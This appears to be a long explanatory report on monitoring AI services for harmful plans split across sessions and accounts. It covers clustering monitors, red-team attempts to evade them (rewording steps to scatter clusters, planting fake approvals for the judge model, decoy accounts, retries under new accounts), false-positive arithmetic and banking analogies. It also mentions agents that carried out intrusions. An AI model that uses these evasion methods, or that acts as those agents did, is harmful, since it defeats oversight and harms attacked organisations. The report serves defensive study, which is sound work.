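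Suppose a provider has stored 10 million requests in 20,000 clusters. Comparing a new request with every centre takes 20,000 comparisons, 500 times fewer than comparing it with every past request. Updating a centre also takes little computation, because software can work out the new average from the old one and the number of members. Rebuilding the clusters by comparing every pair of centres would take about 200 million comparisons. Brown and colleagues found that their monitor's computation per request and its storage both grew roughly in proportion to the number of clusters.

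The second model is the slow part, but most requests never reach it. About 99 per cent of traffic had negligible extra delay.

A provider can compare each new request with every past one until too many accumulate. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this on graphics cards. One card with 40 gigabytes of memory held 6 million past requests without slowing down, but at 7 million the slowest 1 per cent of responses took more than 840 milliseconds. The system can handle over 1,700 requests a second, and at that rate 6 million arrive in about an hour. Merging similar old requests cut the storage needed to a quarter with little loss of accuracy, so one card could hold about four hours of requests. A provider would need many more cards to catch a plan spread over several weeks.

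Storing a cluster's centre takes less space than storing all its steps, but loses detail. A step at the edge of one cluster may be closer to another cluster's centre, even if the step nearest to it is part of the same plan.

### What the monitor caught

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor in simulated traffic with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. They compared it with a single-session monitor.

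| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | FPR per conversation |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Single-session | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Single-session | 55% | 1.47% |

At ten to one, the stateful monitor caught 6 to 12 percentage points more of the campaigns than the single-session monitor did, or between a quarter and a half of those the single-session monitor missed. At a hundred to one, it caught about 11 points more, or a quarter of those missed.

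The single-session monitor did well, although such monitors supposedly can't detect these plans. One refusal is enough for a campaign to count as caught, so a long campaign gives the monitor many chances. Many of these campaigns must also have contained at least one step that looked suspicious on its own. A more careful attacker would leave less evidence for either monitor, because the stateful monitor also starts from the scores of single requests.

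Both monitors caught fewer campaigns at a hundred to one, partly because their thresholds were stricter. At a looser threshold, the stateful monitor caught 85.0 per cent with an FPR of 4.30 per cent. The single-session monitor's FPR was 9.01 per cent when it caught as many. Brown and colleagues say the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, although the comparisons in the table don't show this. A provider's real traffic probably contains far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, which would also lower precision.

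Brown and colleagues measured time to detection as the number of harmful steps before the monitor refuses one. At the looser threshold it was 25.4 steps, compared with 37.2 for a single-session monitor that caught 68.3 per cent of campaigns. They count a missed campaign at its full length, so part of this improvement may come from catching more campaigns rather than catching them sooner. They report that the monitor flags misuse before the most harmful stages, but an attacker who completes 25 steps may have learned a lot about the target.

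### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. Each attacker could see the suspicion scores and which cluster every request had joined, information that real attackers would not normally have. They could also clear the monitor's memory and start again. GPT-5.2 could solve the tasks but the attackers' weaker models generally could not, so success depended on getting help from the protected model.

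The attackers found two weaknesses. Describing the same work in different words could scatter a campaign over several neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. Ambiguous requests also stayed in a cluster's memory too long and kept causing false alarms.

Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to gather evidence from a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest one. Their monitor also removes duplicates from the stored requests and passes only the most suspicious of the rest to the second model. These changes address the scattering of steps among neighbouring clusters, but they would not group together steps that the embedding places far apart.

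Some attackers planted fake approvals and classifier results in their requests to deceive the second model. The monitor caught 528 of these 644 sessions, or 82 per cent. It also caught all 29 sessions in which attackers split a task within one conversation.

In the test, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, in which the attacker presents a harmful task as something like routine code review. Brown and colleagues had not expected this benefit. People who develop a jailbreak try many variants, often under new user IDs, and the variants collect in the same clusters. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, extra text helped only up to about 8,000 tokens.

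The gain may be smaller in practice, because six people who attack a limited set of tasks for two months produce an unusual number of variants. An attacker who perfects a jailbreak on another company's model and then uses it once leaves almost nothing to cluster. Brown and colleagues also say that an attacker who works hard to disguise the tasks can still hide evidence and complete part of the work.

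### Whether the steps of a plan resemble each other

Clustering works only if the steps of a plan are more like each other than like everything else users ask for. This is plausible for an attack on one piece of software, because many of the steps mention that software or use the same tools. It is much less plausible for the office example, where the agent lists files, writes a summary and sends an email. Clustering would group each of those requests with thousands of similar ones from other offices.

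Sun and colleagues argue that the steps of a divided plan often have almost no similarity in an ordinary embedding, so they trained a model to produce embeddings organised by goal instead of by topic. They had language models split each of 8,681 harmful goals into pieces. Training moved the embeddings of a goal's pieces closer to each other and to the embedding of the full goal, and moved those of harmless requests further away. Their system, TwinGate, blocks a request if its embedding from this model is close enough to that of any earlier request.

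On goals it had not trained on, TwinGate blocked at least one piece in over 76 per cent of cases, while blocking fewer than 0.2 per cent of harmless requests. On average, the first block came at about the third piece. The results were far worse when Sun and colleagues replaced the specially trained model with a large general-purpose one. This supports their view that ordinary similarity is not enough, though their opening example illustrates this poorly because all three questions are about electrical faults and house fires.

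Most of the real cases found by content involve repetitive work. *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to summarise conversations and cluster the summaries. The tool found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were coordinated and removed them. In another cluster, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure for sexual role play.

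The distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed were repetitive too. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. For such a network, grouping by content has an advantage over grouping by shared identifiers, because it would put most of the unrelated customers' requests in other clusters.

None of these cases resembles a plan of seven different steps, each sent once. *Clio* reports that its tool finds only patterns across many conversations and is not useful for a single example of extreme misuse. Clustering is therefore likely to work best against large or repeated campaigns and worst against a short plan whose steps concern different subjects.

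In August 2026, several months after the TwinGate paper, its lead author published the study of unlinkable accounts discussed earlier. It tests TwinGate and an imitation of Brown and colleagues' monitor on divided programming tasks. Sun and colleagues allowed each monitor to block at most 1 per cent of harmless requests for the same functions as the attacks, and at most 0.5 per cent of unrelated requests. Within those limits, neither monitor stopped any attacks. TwinGate settings that met only the first limit blocked 43 to 63 per cent of unrelated requests.

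This result is a strong reason not to move TwinGate to a different kind of traffic without retraining it. It is weaker evidence against Brown and colleagues' design, because the imitation of it used a very small language model as its judge, which gave nearly every request the same score.

### A class doing one exercise

Unrelated people can also send similar requests. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes this problem in image classifiers. A security camera sends a series of almost identical stills, which may look like versions of one picture that an attacker is repeatedly altering.

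For agents, an example is a class of 30 students who all do the same five-step exercise in network security. Suppose each step gets a suspicion score of 0.4, and the monitor adds up the ten highest scores in a cluster and calls the second model if the total reaches 2.5. One student's requests total 2.0, which is below the threshold. Three students send 15 requests between them, and the ten highest scores total 4.0. An attacker who sends seven different steps from seven accounts, also at 0.4 each, reaches only 2.8. The monitor sends both clusters to the second model, but it gives the class a higher score than the attacker.

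Removing duplicates before adding up the scores would help a lot. If the monitor recognised the students' requests as copies, the class's requests would be reduced to five distinct items with a total score of 2.0, and only the attacker's cluster would reach the second model. But students word their questions differently and make different mistakes, so some of their requests would still count as new evidence.

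As another protection against repetition, TwinGate uses a second, ordinary embedding to check whether a new request means nearly the same as an earlier one. If it does, the new request gets the earlier decision. Once the first student's question has passed, close copies of it will pass too. But if TwinGate wrongly blocks the first student, it will also block classmates who ask the same question. Sun and colleagues removed repeated requests from their test data, so the low false positive rate is weak evidence of how a class would fare.

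A security class is an especially hard case because capture-the-flag tasks are common homework. The tasks that represented attacks in Brown and colleagues' experiment could appear in a real course. They instruct their second model to treat repeated attempts at an exploit across sessions as strong evidence of misuse, and a class produces such attempts. According to the instructions, this policy is deliberately cautious and may block legitimate defensive work. The suspicion scores could add to the problem, since *Clio* reports that Anthropic's safety classifiers had wrongly flagged several clusters of programming questions related to security.

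Professionals can also form such a cluster. When a serious flaw in popular software becomes public, thousands of administrators may ask about it in the same week, and some may request code to test their own servers. An attacker who asks about the flaw that week will be in the same cluster. If a provider refused everyone in the cluster, the administrators' servers would stay unpatched for longer.

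The monitor could compare the steps in each account. Each student normally does the whole exercise, so every account contains roughly the same steps. In a distributed campaign, the accounts contain different steps, and some steps depend on results from another account. A cluster with complementary steps is therefore more suspicious than one in which many accounts repeat the same sequence. This test would keep the monitor from flagging most classes, but not a group project in which each student does one part.

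Anthropic did not take automatic action based only on Clio's clusters, partly because they might include harmless users. Brown and colleagues' monitor refuses requests as they arrive, so it can stop an attack in progress, but a student could also lose access in the middle of an exercise.

### When the requests are identical

Even a model that reads requests better could not always tell whether accounts are working together. Suppose three accounts each ask for one function, and the three functions together make a harmful program. The accounts may belong to three unrelated developers, or to one attacker who receives all three functions and combines them elsewhere. Sun and colleagues prove that if everything the provider can observe is the same in both, no monitor that relies on those observations can tell the two cases apart.

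They also tested a monitor with perfect knowledge of which function each request would supply. It kept one record for all users and blocked any request that would complete a harmful set. This stopped every attack but also blocked about 22 per cent of harmless requests for the same functions. When the monitor kept a separate record for each account, it blocked no harmless requests and stopped no attacks, because the attacker used a new account for every request.

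The harmless requests were the generated ones described earlier, so the 22 per cent is not a forecast for real traffic. With only one harmless request per attack request, one of the ordinary monitors cut the attacker's success on the first attempt to about 40 per cent while staying within the limits on blocking harmless requests.

An account's history can provide some of the missing evidence. If harmless requests for a function keep coming from the same established users, a provider can be stricter with new users. In a simulation of this favourable case, such a rule stopped every attack while blocking about 0.8 per cent of the harmless requests for the same functions. When the harmless users were also always new, stopping every attack required blocking 17.5 per cent of those requests.

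Even in the favourable case, the protection weakened once attackers could try again after a refusal. With at most 1 per cent of harmless requests blocked, attackers succeeded 37 per cent of the time with two attempts at each step and 92 per cent with sixteen. A provider that groups accounts by content therefore also needs to make new accounts hard to obtain or limit repeated attempts. Otherwise, an attacker can keep rewording a refused step under new accounts until one version passes.

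## Setting the alert threshold and counting false positives

Most of the monitors described so far score each session, user or group of accounts, and someone has to choose the score at which they raise an alert. Lowering this threshold catches more attackers, but attackers are so rare that nearly all the extra alerts are about innocent people.

### When harm is rare

Suppose a provider has a million users in a month, and 100 of them are carrying out decomposed plans. Its monitor has a recall of 75 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, both counted per user. It flags 75 of the 100 attackers and 9,999 of the other 999,900 users. Precision is 75 ÷ (75 + 9,999), or about 0.7 per cent, so reviewers must check about 134 alerts for each attacker they find.

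The same calculation works for any monitor. If *r* is the recall, *f* the FPR and *b* the base rate, then:

precision = *rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The numerator is the share of all users who are harmful and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share who are harmless and flagged. When *b* is tiny, the harmless share is much larger, so improving recall raises precision only slightly, and reducing the FPR raises it far more. A monitor that caught all 100 attackers at the same FPR would still have a precision of only 1 per cent.

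| FPR per user | Attackers flagged | Innocent users flagged | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 75 | 9,999 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 75 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 75 | 100 | 43% |
| 0.0075% | 75 | 75 | 50% |

For half of the alerts to be right, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one innocent user in 13,300.

The figure of 100 attackers is an assumption, since the real base rate is unknown. At an FPR of 1 per cent, precision would be 7 per cent with 1,000 attackers in the million and 0.07 per cent with ten. A provider therefore can't forecast its precision before it switches the monitor on, but it can measure precision afterwards by reviewing a random sample of the alerts.

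### A low rate per session can be a high rate per user

If a monitor has an FPR of 0.1 per cent per session and its errors are independent, it will flag about 18 per cent of harmless users at least once in 200 sessions, because the chance of never flagging such a user is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent. Brown and colleagues' stateful monitor had an FPR of 1.47 per cent per conversation in the traffic where harmless conversations were most common. At that rate, and again assuming independent errors, 95 per cent of harmless users would be flagged at least once in 200 conversations.

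Real errors are correlated. A monitor that wrongly flags a security tester's work on Monday will probably do so again on Tuesday, so the false alarms fall on fewer people, who each get more of them. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of sessions, a million users with 200 sessions each would get 200,000 false alarms in total, however the errors were distributed. If those alarms all fell on 1 per cent of the users, the monitor would flag each of those 10,000 people 20 times on average.

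A provider should therefore report the share of harmless users it flags, the number of alerts per flagged user, and the period covered. An FPR of 1 per cent per user per month becomes 11 per cent over a year if errors are independent from month to month.

### Precision from balanced test data

Published precision figures often come from test sets where attacks are common. Isak and Dressman tested their inventory detector, Magnet, on 168 attacks and 168 other scenarios. Magnet caught 126 of the attacks and raised about six false alarms, so its precision was about 95 per cent.

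Six false alarms in 168 harmless cases is a false positive rate of 3.6 per cent. Among a million users with 100 attackers, a detector with the same recall and false positive rate would flag 75 attackers and about 35,700 innocent people, a precision of 0.2 per cent. Precision falls because there are far more harmless users, even though the detector is equally good.

Dividing recall by the FPR gives the factor by which an alert raises the odds that a case is harmful. For Magnet, this is 75 ÷ 3.6, or about 21. In the test, the odds started at 1 to 1, and an alert raised them to about 21 to 1. With one attacker in 10,000 users, the odds start at 1 to 9,999, and an alert raises them only to about 1 to 476. The factor would have to be about 10,000 for an alert to be right half the time at that base rate.

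The 0.2 per cent precision is not a forecast for Magnet, partly because failed attacks may have caused some of the false alarms. There were also only six false alarms, so the true FPR on such scenarios could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 7.6 per cent. Even at 1.3 per cent, precision would be only 0.6 per cent.

### What banks get from their alerts

Banks have worked with low precision for decades. *Getting to Effectiveness* is a survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an advocacy group for large banks in the United States. In 2017, these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about one report for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that tracked whether law enforcement followed up with questions, the median follow-up rate was 4 per cent of reports. If that rate held for all 19 banks, about one alert in 625 would have led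 to an inquiry.

Structuring accounted for 18 per cent of alerts at the banks that sorted them by type, and 3,545 of their reports on structuring led to inquiries.

The yield from alerts depends heavily on the type of customer. The consultancy EY (2018) asked institutions what happened to their alerts, mostly in their European operations.

| Outcome of alerts | Retail banking | Corporate banking | Wealth management | Markets |
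|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Led to a suspicious activity report | 14.0% | 6.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Deserved investigation, but no report | 9.1% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 6.2% |
| Came from data errors | 1.1% | 15.0% | 0.3% | 9.0% |
| Dismissed at first review | 75.7% | 69.0% | 84.7% | 84.6% |

An alert in retail banking was 70 times as likely to lead to a report as one in a trading business. Some trading businesses had no alert that led to a report in a year. Data errors are the easiest to fix, since a corporate bank could remove about one alert in seven by cleaning its records, without changing any rule. An AI provider should likewise look for broken logs and mislabelled accounts before it adjusts a threshold.

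Reviewing alerts and filing reports takes a lot of staff time. The Bank Policy Institute (2024) calculated that 15 large banks spent 21.41 working hours per report filed, while FinCEN estimated 1.98 hours. The two figures measure different things, because the banks included time spent on alerts that led to no report. In a joint letter, five trade groups (BPI, ICBA, FTA, SIFMA and AGA, 2024) complained that FinCEN leaves out the time spent reviewing alerts and turning them into cases. These groups represent the businesses that pay for this work, so they have a reason to estimate high.

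Dividing 21.41 hours per report by 25 alerts per report gives about 51 minutes per alert, though the two surveys covered different years and different banks. At that pace, the provider in the first example would need more than 50 full-time reviewers to review a month's alerts and find its 75 attackers.

### How much the reports help

US institutions filed 4.3 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2022 and 4.8 million in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN. Few of them concern people the authorities are investigating. In fiscal 2025, the subjects of five FBI programmes listed by FinCEN, covering areas such as complex financial crime and terrorism, appeared in about 20,000 reports, or 0.4 per cent of the year's total, although other agencies use the reports too.

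Counting only the reports that start an investigation would understate the value of reporting. The criminal investigators of the US tax service opened 11.7 per cent of their fiscal 2025 cases because of a report from a bank or other business. Nearly all of those cases began with a suspicious activity report, and only about 1 per cent of all new cases began with a currency transaction report. Yet in two-thirds of the new cases, the main subject had a currency transaction report on file. Many of these reports may have been useful background once investigators had a name to look up, though some of the overlap is probably coincidence, because many business owners handle large sums of cash. An AI provider may also find it worthwhile to store signals that are too weak for an alert, for use in later investigations.

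Nobody knows how useful the reports are overall. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) explains that law enforcement agencies usually don't track their usefulness, so FinCEN can't tell banks which reports helped. FinCEN surveys the people who use its data, but GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found that only 2 to 10 per cent responded between 2018 and 2022. GAO also found no complete government-wide data on the results of illicit finance investigations.

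An AI provider can do much better because it both raises the alerts and investigates them. It can therefore record the outcome of every alert and use the results to correct the monitor.

### The claim that 95 per cent of alerts are false

Writers on money laundering often say that 90 to 95 per cent of banks' alerts are false. In *End the False Positive Alerts Plague*, a guest post on a detection software vendor's site, Furst (2017) attributes this range to an unnamed report by the accounting firm PwC. McKinsey's *The new frontier in anti–money laundering* puts the share at up to 90 per cent and gives no source. McKinsey's *The investigator-centered approach to financial crime* (2020) puts it above 90 per cent at most banks. Swift, which runs the main messaging network between banks, gives a range of about 70 to 95 per cent and warns that the data are hard to collate.

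The Bank Policy Institute's survey is better evidence because it counted alerts and reports. It implies that about 96 per cent of alerts led to no report. The share of false alerts could be lower, because one report can cover several alerts and EY's results show that some alerts deserve investigation even though the bank reports nothing. It could also be higher, because a report records a suspicion, not a proven crime, so some of the alerts that led to reports were about innocent customers.

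This figure is one minus precision, though writers often call it a false positive rate. In the example with 100 attackers in a million, a monitor whose alerts were wrong 95 per cent of the time would flag 75 attackers and 1,425 innocent users. Its FPR would be 0.14 per cent, a seventh of the 1 per cent assumed at the start, so a provider that matched the banks' record at that base rate would be doing well.

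### Why penalties for misses can spoil the reports

Banks have a strong incentive to report too many transactions. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models this mathematically. A bank handles a transaction and can pay to monitor it, which produces either a high or a low signal of laundering. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The government learns only whether the bank filed a report, and decides how hard to investigate. The bank is fined if investigators prove laundering that it did not report, but it is not fined for reporting an innocent customer.

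If the fine is very low, the bank doesn't monitor at all, because monitoring costs money. If the fine is moderate, the bank monitors and reports the high signals. If the fine is very high, the bank also reports the low signals to avoid being fined. It then reports every transaction, so investigators learn nothing from a report.

Suppose, for example, that 100 of 1,000 transactions are laundering and that the signal is right 90 per cent of the time. The signal will be high for 90 laundering transactions and 90 innocent ones. If a bank reports only those 180 transactions, half of its reports are correct. If it reports all 1,000, only a tenth are correct.

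Of the 820 transactions with a low signal, only ten are laundering. Suppose a report costs $100 and investigators uncover a tenth of unreported laundering. If the bank doesn't report a low-signal transaction, its chance of being fined is 10/820 × 1/10, or about 0.12 per cent. Filing is therefore cheaper on average once the fine exceeds $82,000, even though the bank thinks the customer is almost certainly innocent.

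As fines rise in the model, prosecutions first increase and then fall back to what they would be with no reports. Takáts recommends lower fines, or a fee for each report, because each extra report makes the others less informative and the bank otherwise has no reason to take that into account. The model also implies that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate harder, which already makes the bank more likely to be caught failing to report.

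US figures fit the model. FinCEN's fines for failure to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and banks filed more and more reports. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, but the decline may have had other causes, because US law enforcement changed a great deal after the attacks of September 2001.

*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses a better comparison, between changes in reporting at inspected Italian banks and changes at other banks. Inspections led to more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. This doesn't refute the model, in which moderate pressure improves reporting, but it shows that more pressure does not always make reports worse.

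The model depends on investigators being unable to see how suspicious the bank was. But an AI provider can attach a score and the supporting evidence to each alert, so reviewers can start with the strongest cases. Even so, if managers blame the monitoring team for every missed attack and never for a wrongly flagged customer, the team will keep lowering the threshold. Giving the team a fixed amount of reviewers' time would work somewhat like Takáts's fee, because each weak alert would take time away from a stronger one.

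### Ways to reduce the number of alerts

The most common method at banks is staged review. In EY's survey, 89 per cent of institutions had a first team that removed obvious false alarms and passed the rest to specialists. Two-thirds of all investigators worked on that first review. An AI provider can give much of this work to a second, slower model that reads the flagged user's whole history. If this model sent 90 per cent of the flagged attackers and 5 per cent of the flagged innocent users to human reviewers, they would review 68 attackers and 500 innocent users, and precision would rise from 0.7 to 12 per cent. The gain would be smaller if both models misclassified the same innocent work as an attack, as they might with a security tester's.

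The provider can also divide users into risk groups and set a threshold for each. Suppose that 50,000 of the million users have agents with powerful tools, such as network scanners, and that 80 of the 100 attackers are among them. If the provider monitored only this group, it would flag 60 attackers and 499 innocent users. It would miss 15 attackers it had caught before but avoid 95 per cent of the false alarms. McKinsey reports that some unnamed institutions tripled the share of alerts that led to reports by dividing customers and transactions into finer groups.

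The FPR is likely to be higher than the example assumes in the group with powerful tools, because legitimate work with those tools looks more like an attack. At 5 per cent, the monitor would flag about 2,500 innocent users in that group instead of 499. Attackers can also move to whichever group gets less scrutiny, so the provider should keep some monitoring in every group.

Banks increasingly use machine learning to rank their alerts. HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), from Hong Kong's banking regulator, describes a global bank that monitors more than a billion transactions a month. After the bank replaced its fixed rules with a learned model, false positives fell by 60 per cent and it detected two to four times as much suspicious activity. If 5 per cent of alerts had been correct before, these changes would raise that share to between 21 and 34 per cent.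 McKinsey had earlier estimated that machine learning could cut false reports by 20 to 30 per cent.

The results come from the bank itself, and HKMA is promoting the technology. HKMA also doesn't explain what the bank counted as a detection. Even if the improvement is real, a 60 per cent cut is much smaller than an AI provider needs, as the table for the million users shows.

| Method | Attackers flagged | Innocent users flagged | Precision |
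|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original monitor | 75 | 9,999 | 0.7% |
| Better ranking, 60% fewer false alarms | 75 | 4,000 | 1.8% |
| High-risk group only | 60 | 499 | 11% |
| Second stage | 68 | 500 | 12% |
| High-risk group and second stage | 54 | 25 | 68% |

The last row assumes that the two methods make independent errors, which is optimistic. Its high precision also means that the provider would now miss 46 of the 100 attackers.

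Two other methods reduce the number of alerts that need ranking. One of HKMA's digital banks checks the photos that customers submit when they open accounts for faces and rooms that appeared in earlier frauds. This cut its later alerts by 25 per cent, largely because fewer criminals got accounts. McKinsey found that at one global bank, about half of the flagged transactions would not have needed investigation if the bank had connected its divisions' data, in part because some divisions had already cleared the people involved. An AI provider should likewise share a reviewer's decision to clear a user with every team and monitor that might flag the same work again.

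### Fitting the threshold to the reviewers

Once the provider has a ranked list, it can review as many cases as its staff can handle. The figures below are invented, again for a million users with 100 attackers.

| Threshold | Attackers flagged | Innocent users flagged | Precision | Extra innocent users per extra attacker |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict | 40 | 200 | 17% | 5 |
| Medium | 60 | 1,500 | 4% | 65 |
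| Loose | 75 | 9,999 | 0.7% | 567 |

A team that can review 1,600 cases a month would choose the medium threshold. This keeps the queue manageable, but because the limit depends on staffing, the team would still review only 1,600 cases if attacks doubled. An attacker could also fill the queue with suspicious-looking decoy accounts, so that the accounts carrying out the attack fell below the cut-off. The provider should therefore fix a score above which staff review every case, however long the queue, and hire more reviewers if they can't keep up.

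The last column matters more than precision when deciding whether to loosen the threshold. Moving from medium to loose flags 15 more attackers and about 8,500 more innocent users, so each added case has a 0.18 per cent chance of being an attacker. If a review costs $50 and a missed attack does $50,000 of damage, any case with more than a 0.1 per cent chance of being an attack is worth reviewing. At those costs, the provider should choose the loose threshold, even though more than 99 per cent of its alerts would be wrong.

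This calculation leaves out the harm to innocent users whose conversations strangers would read. It also applies only to the decision to review. Closing an account harms an innocent person far more than a review does, so it needs a much higher probability of guilt.

Governments face a similar choice with reporting thresholds. GAO calculated that the $10,000 cash threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if the Treasury had adjusted it for inflation. That adjustment would have cut the number of currency transaction reports by at least 90 per cent in every year since 2014. An earlier GAO review cites FinCEN's estimate that doubling the reporting thresholds would have cut banks' currency transaction reports by 65 per cent in 2018, but their suspicious activity reports by only 21 per cent.

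Law enforcement agencies were generally worried about losing currency transaction reports. In 2023 they opened fewer than 3 per cent of those filed over the previous decade, so they would not have missed most of them, but it is hard to predict which ones an investigator will need. A provider can easily count the alerts that a higher threshold would remove, but can find out how useful they were only by reviewing some of them.

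### Looking for missed cases

Reviewers normally look only at alerts, so a campaign that stays below the threshold never enters the provider's statistics. The random reviews of unflagged users suggested earlier can reveal such campaigns, but finding none in a small sample is weak evidence that none exist.

Suppose reviewers read the histories of 300 unflagged users and find no attackers. If a share *p* of all unflagged users were attackers, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent. The sample therefore rules out only rates above about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, so a million unflagged users could still include 10,000 attackers. As a rule of thumb, if a sample of *n* users contains no attackers, the rate could still be as high as 3/*n*.

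The rule also applies to tests of false positives. To show that an FPR is below 0.0075 per cent, a provider would need to test about 40,000 harmless users without a single false alarm. No test described so far had nearly that many users.

In the first example, the monitor missed 25 attackers among about 990,000 unflagged users. A random sample of 300 of these users would have less than a 1 per cent chance of including any of the attackers. Reviewers would have to read about 112,000 randomly chosen histories to have a 95 per cent chance of reading at least one attacker's.

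Banks learn more from a small sample by taking it from just below the threshold. They call this below-the-line testing, and usually also check the alerts just above the threshold. The share of institutions in EY's survey that tested both sides rose from 36 per cent in 2014 to 74 per cent in 2018. Suppose ten of the 25 missed attackers are among the 5,000 users with the highest scores below the threshold. A sample of 300 from this group would have a 6 per cent chance of including any particular one of the ten, and a 46 per cent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.94¹⁰). If the reviewers found one attacker, the best estimate would be about 17 in the whole group, because they had read about one history in 17. The provider could then decide whether to lower the threshold and review 5,000 more alerts.

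This method works best for finding attackers who almost triggered an alert. Someone who divides a plan well may score no higher than an ordinary user, so a sample from just below the threshold will never include them. The provider should therefore take part of its sample from all unflagged users, perhaps with more from those who have powerful tools. When the provider combines the parts, it has to weight each case by the number of users that case represents, or it will overstate how common attackers are.

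Every such estimate assumes that reviewers recognise an attack when they read one. If they recognise only half of attacks, then after finding none in 300 histories, the true attack rate could be as high as 2 per cent, rather than 1 per cent. A provider can test the reviewers by adding records of staged attacks to the sample without telling them which records are staged.

Staged attacks can also test the monitor. If it catches 45 of 60, its recall on attacks of that kind is probably between 63 and 84 per cent. Estimating recall this way takes far less work than reading 112,000 private histories, but the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the staff imitate real attackers.

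## Reviewing alerts and acting on them

After a monitor raises an alert, someone has to decide whether the user did anything wrong and how to respond. Banks have an established procedure for this and may take weeks to file a report. An AI provider can follow the same order of steps but usually has to act much faster.

### From alert to report at a bank

In the earlier example, a customer brought in $12,000, learned that the bank would have to report it, and deposited only $9,000. The cashier refers this to the bank's investigators, and the referral counts as an alert, like one from the bank's software. An analyst checks the customer's history and either dismisses the alert or opens a case. Staff working on the case collect more evidence, such as the customer's occupation and earlier deposits, and decide whether to file a suspicious activity report. If they file one, the bank keeps monitoring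 the account. Large banks may have a department for each stage, according to FFIEC, while at a small bank one person may handle several.

The bank generally has 30 calendar days to file a report after first detecting facts that might justify one. It gets another 30 if it has not identified a suspect. If the activity continues, FinCEN describes an optional timetable in which the bank files its first report on day 30 and a second on day 150, covering the 90 days after the first. Banks don't have to record why they decided against filing a report, although FFIEC still has examiners check for a procedure for recording those reasons.

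Federal law forbids the bank to tell the customer about the report, since a customer who knew could move the money or destroy evidence. The law also protects the bank from lawsuits over the report, including for not notifying the customer. The bank can still ask ordinary questions about where the cash came from, but an innocent customer cannot read the report or correct it.

If reports on one customer accumulate, examiners expect the bank to have a procedure for considering whether to close the account. The bank can't cite the reports as its reason, so the customer may lose the account without an explanation they could contest. Wrongful closures are also hard to count, because customers don't know what to dispute.

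### What AI providers disclose

AI providers mostly set their own procedures and publish only totals. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). In the later period, it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About 11 per cent of appeals succeeded, up from about 3 per cent in the earlier period.

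The 42,000 successful appeals are 0.4 per cent of the bans, but this is not the error rate, because most banned users never appealed. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the others, about 1.2 million would have been mistakes. The true number is probably far lower, because innocent people have more reason to appeal than people who run thousands of fake accounts. The totals also include every kind of ban, such as those for opening an account in an unsupported country, so they don't show how often Anthropic wrongly bans people for a suspected decomposed plan.

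A banned user appeals by logging in to the banned account and filling in a form, according to Anthropic's help page on warnings and appeals. People banned from individual plans for breaking the usage policy can still export their data, which makes a mistaken ban less damaging.

The figures Anthropic regularly publishes on its reports to authorities concern child abuse material. It sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026, and 12,614 of them came from matching files against known images. A match with a known image is strong evidence by itself, but to recognise a plan split into many actions, someone has to interpret several of them together. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic notified the authorities and, where appropriate, the organisations under attack.

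### Weeks for a report, hours for an attack

In that campaign, according to Anthropic, the agent typically needed one to four hours to scan a target, find a weakness and break in, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. Copying and sorting a database typically took the agent another two to six hours. Anthropic's investigation took ten days. In the 30 days a bank has to file a report, an agent working at that rate could copy and sort at least 120 databases one after another.

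In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and spread through several of its internal systems over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It also used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

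Faster analysis helps a provider find the rest of a campaign, but even an hour is too long when an agent is about to send out stolen passwords. Software must therefore decide within seconds whether to allow the next action, and a person can decide later what to do about the account.

### Choosing a response

| Response | How soon it takes effect | What it prevents | Cost to an innocent user |
|---|---|---|---|
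| Closer watching | At once | Nothing by itself | Loss of privacy |
| Delaying an action | At once | That action, until someone decides | Minutes or days of waiting |
| Asking for verification | When the user responds | Further work by people who can't pass | Time and personal documents |
| Refusal | At once | That request, unless the user rewords it | One unfinished task |
| Suspension | At once | All work in that account | All work stops, perhaps for weeks |

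The best first response to an ambiguous alert is often to delay a single action. The provider can hold back the one step that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or deleting a database, while the agent continues drafting, reading and testing. If the alert was wrong, the user has only lost some time. A delay is less suitable when waiting is dangerous, for example when a company needs its agent to shut out an intruder.

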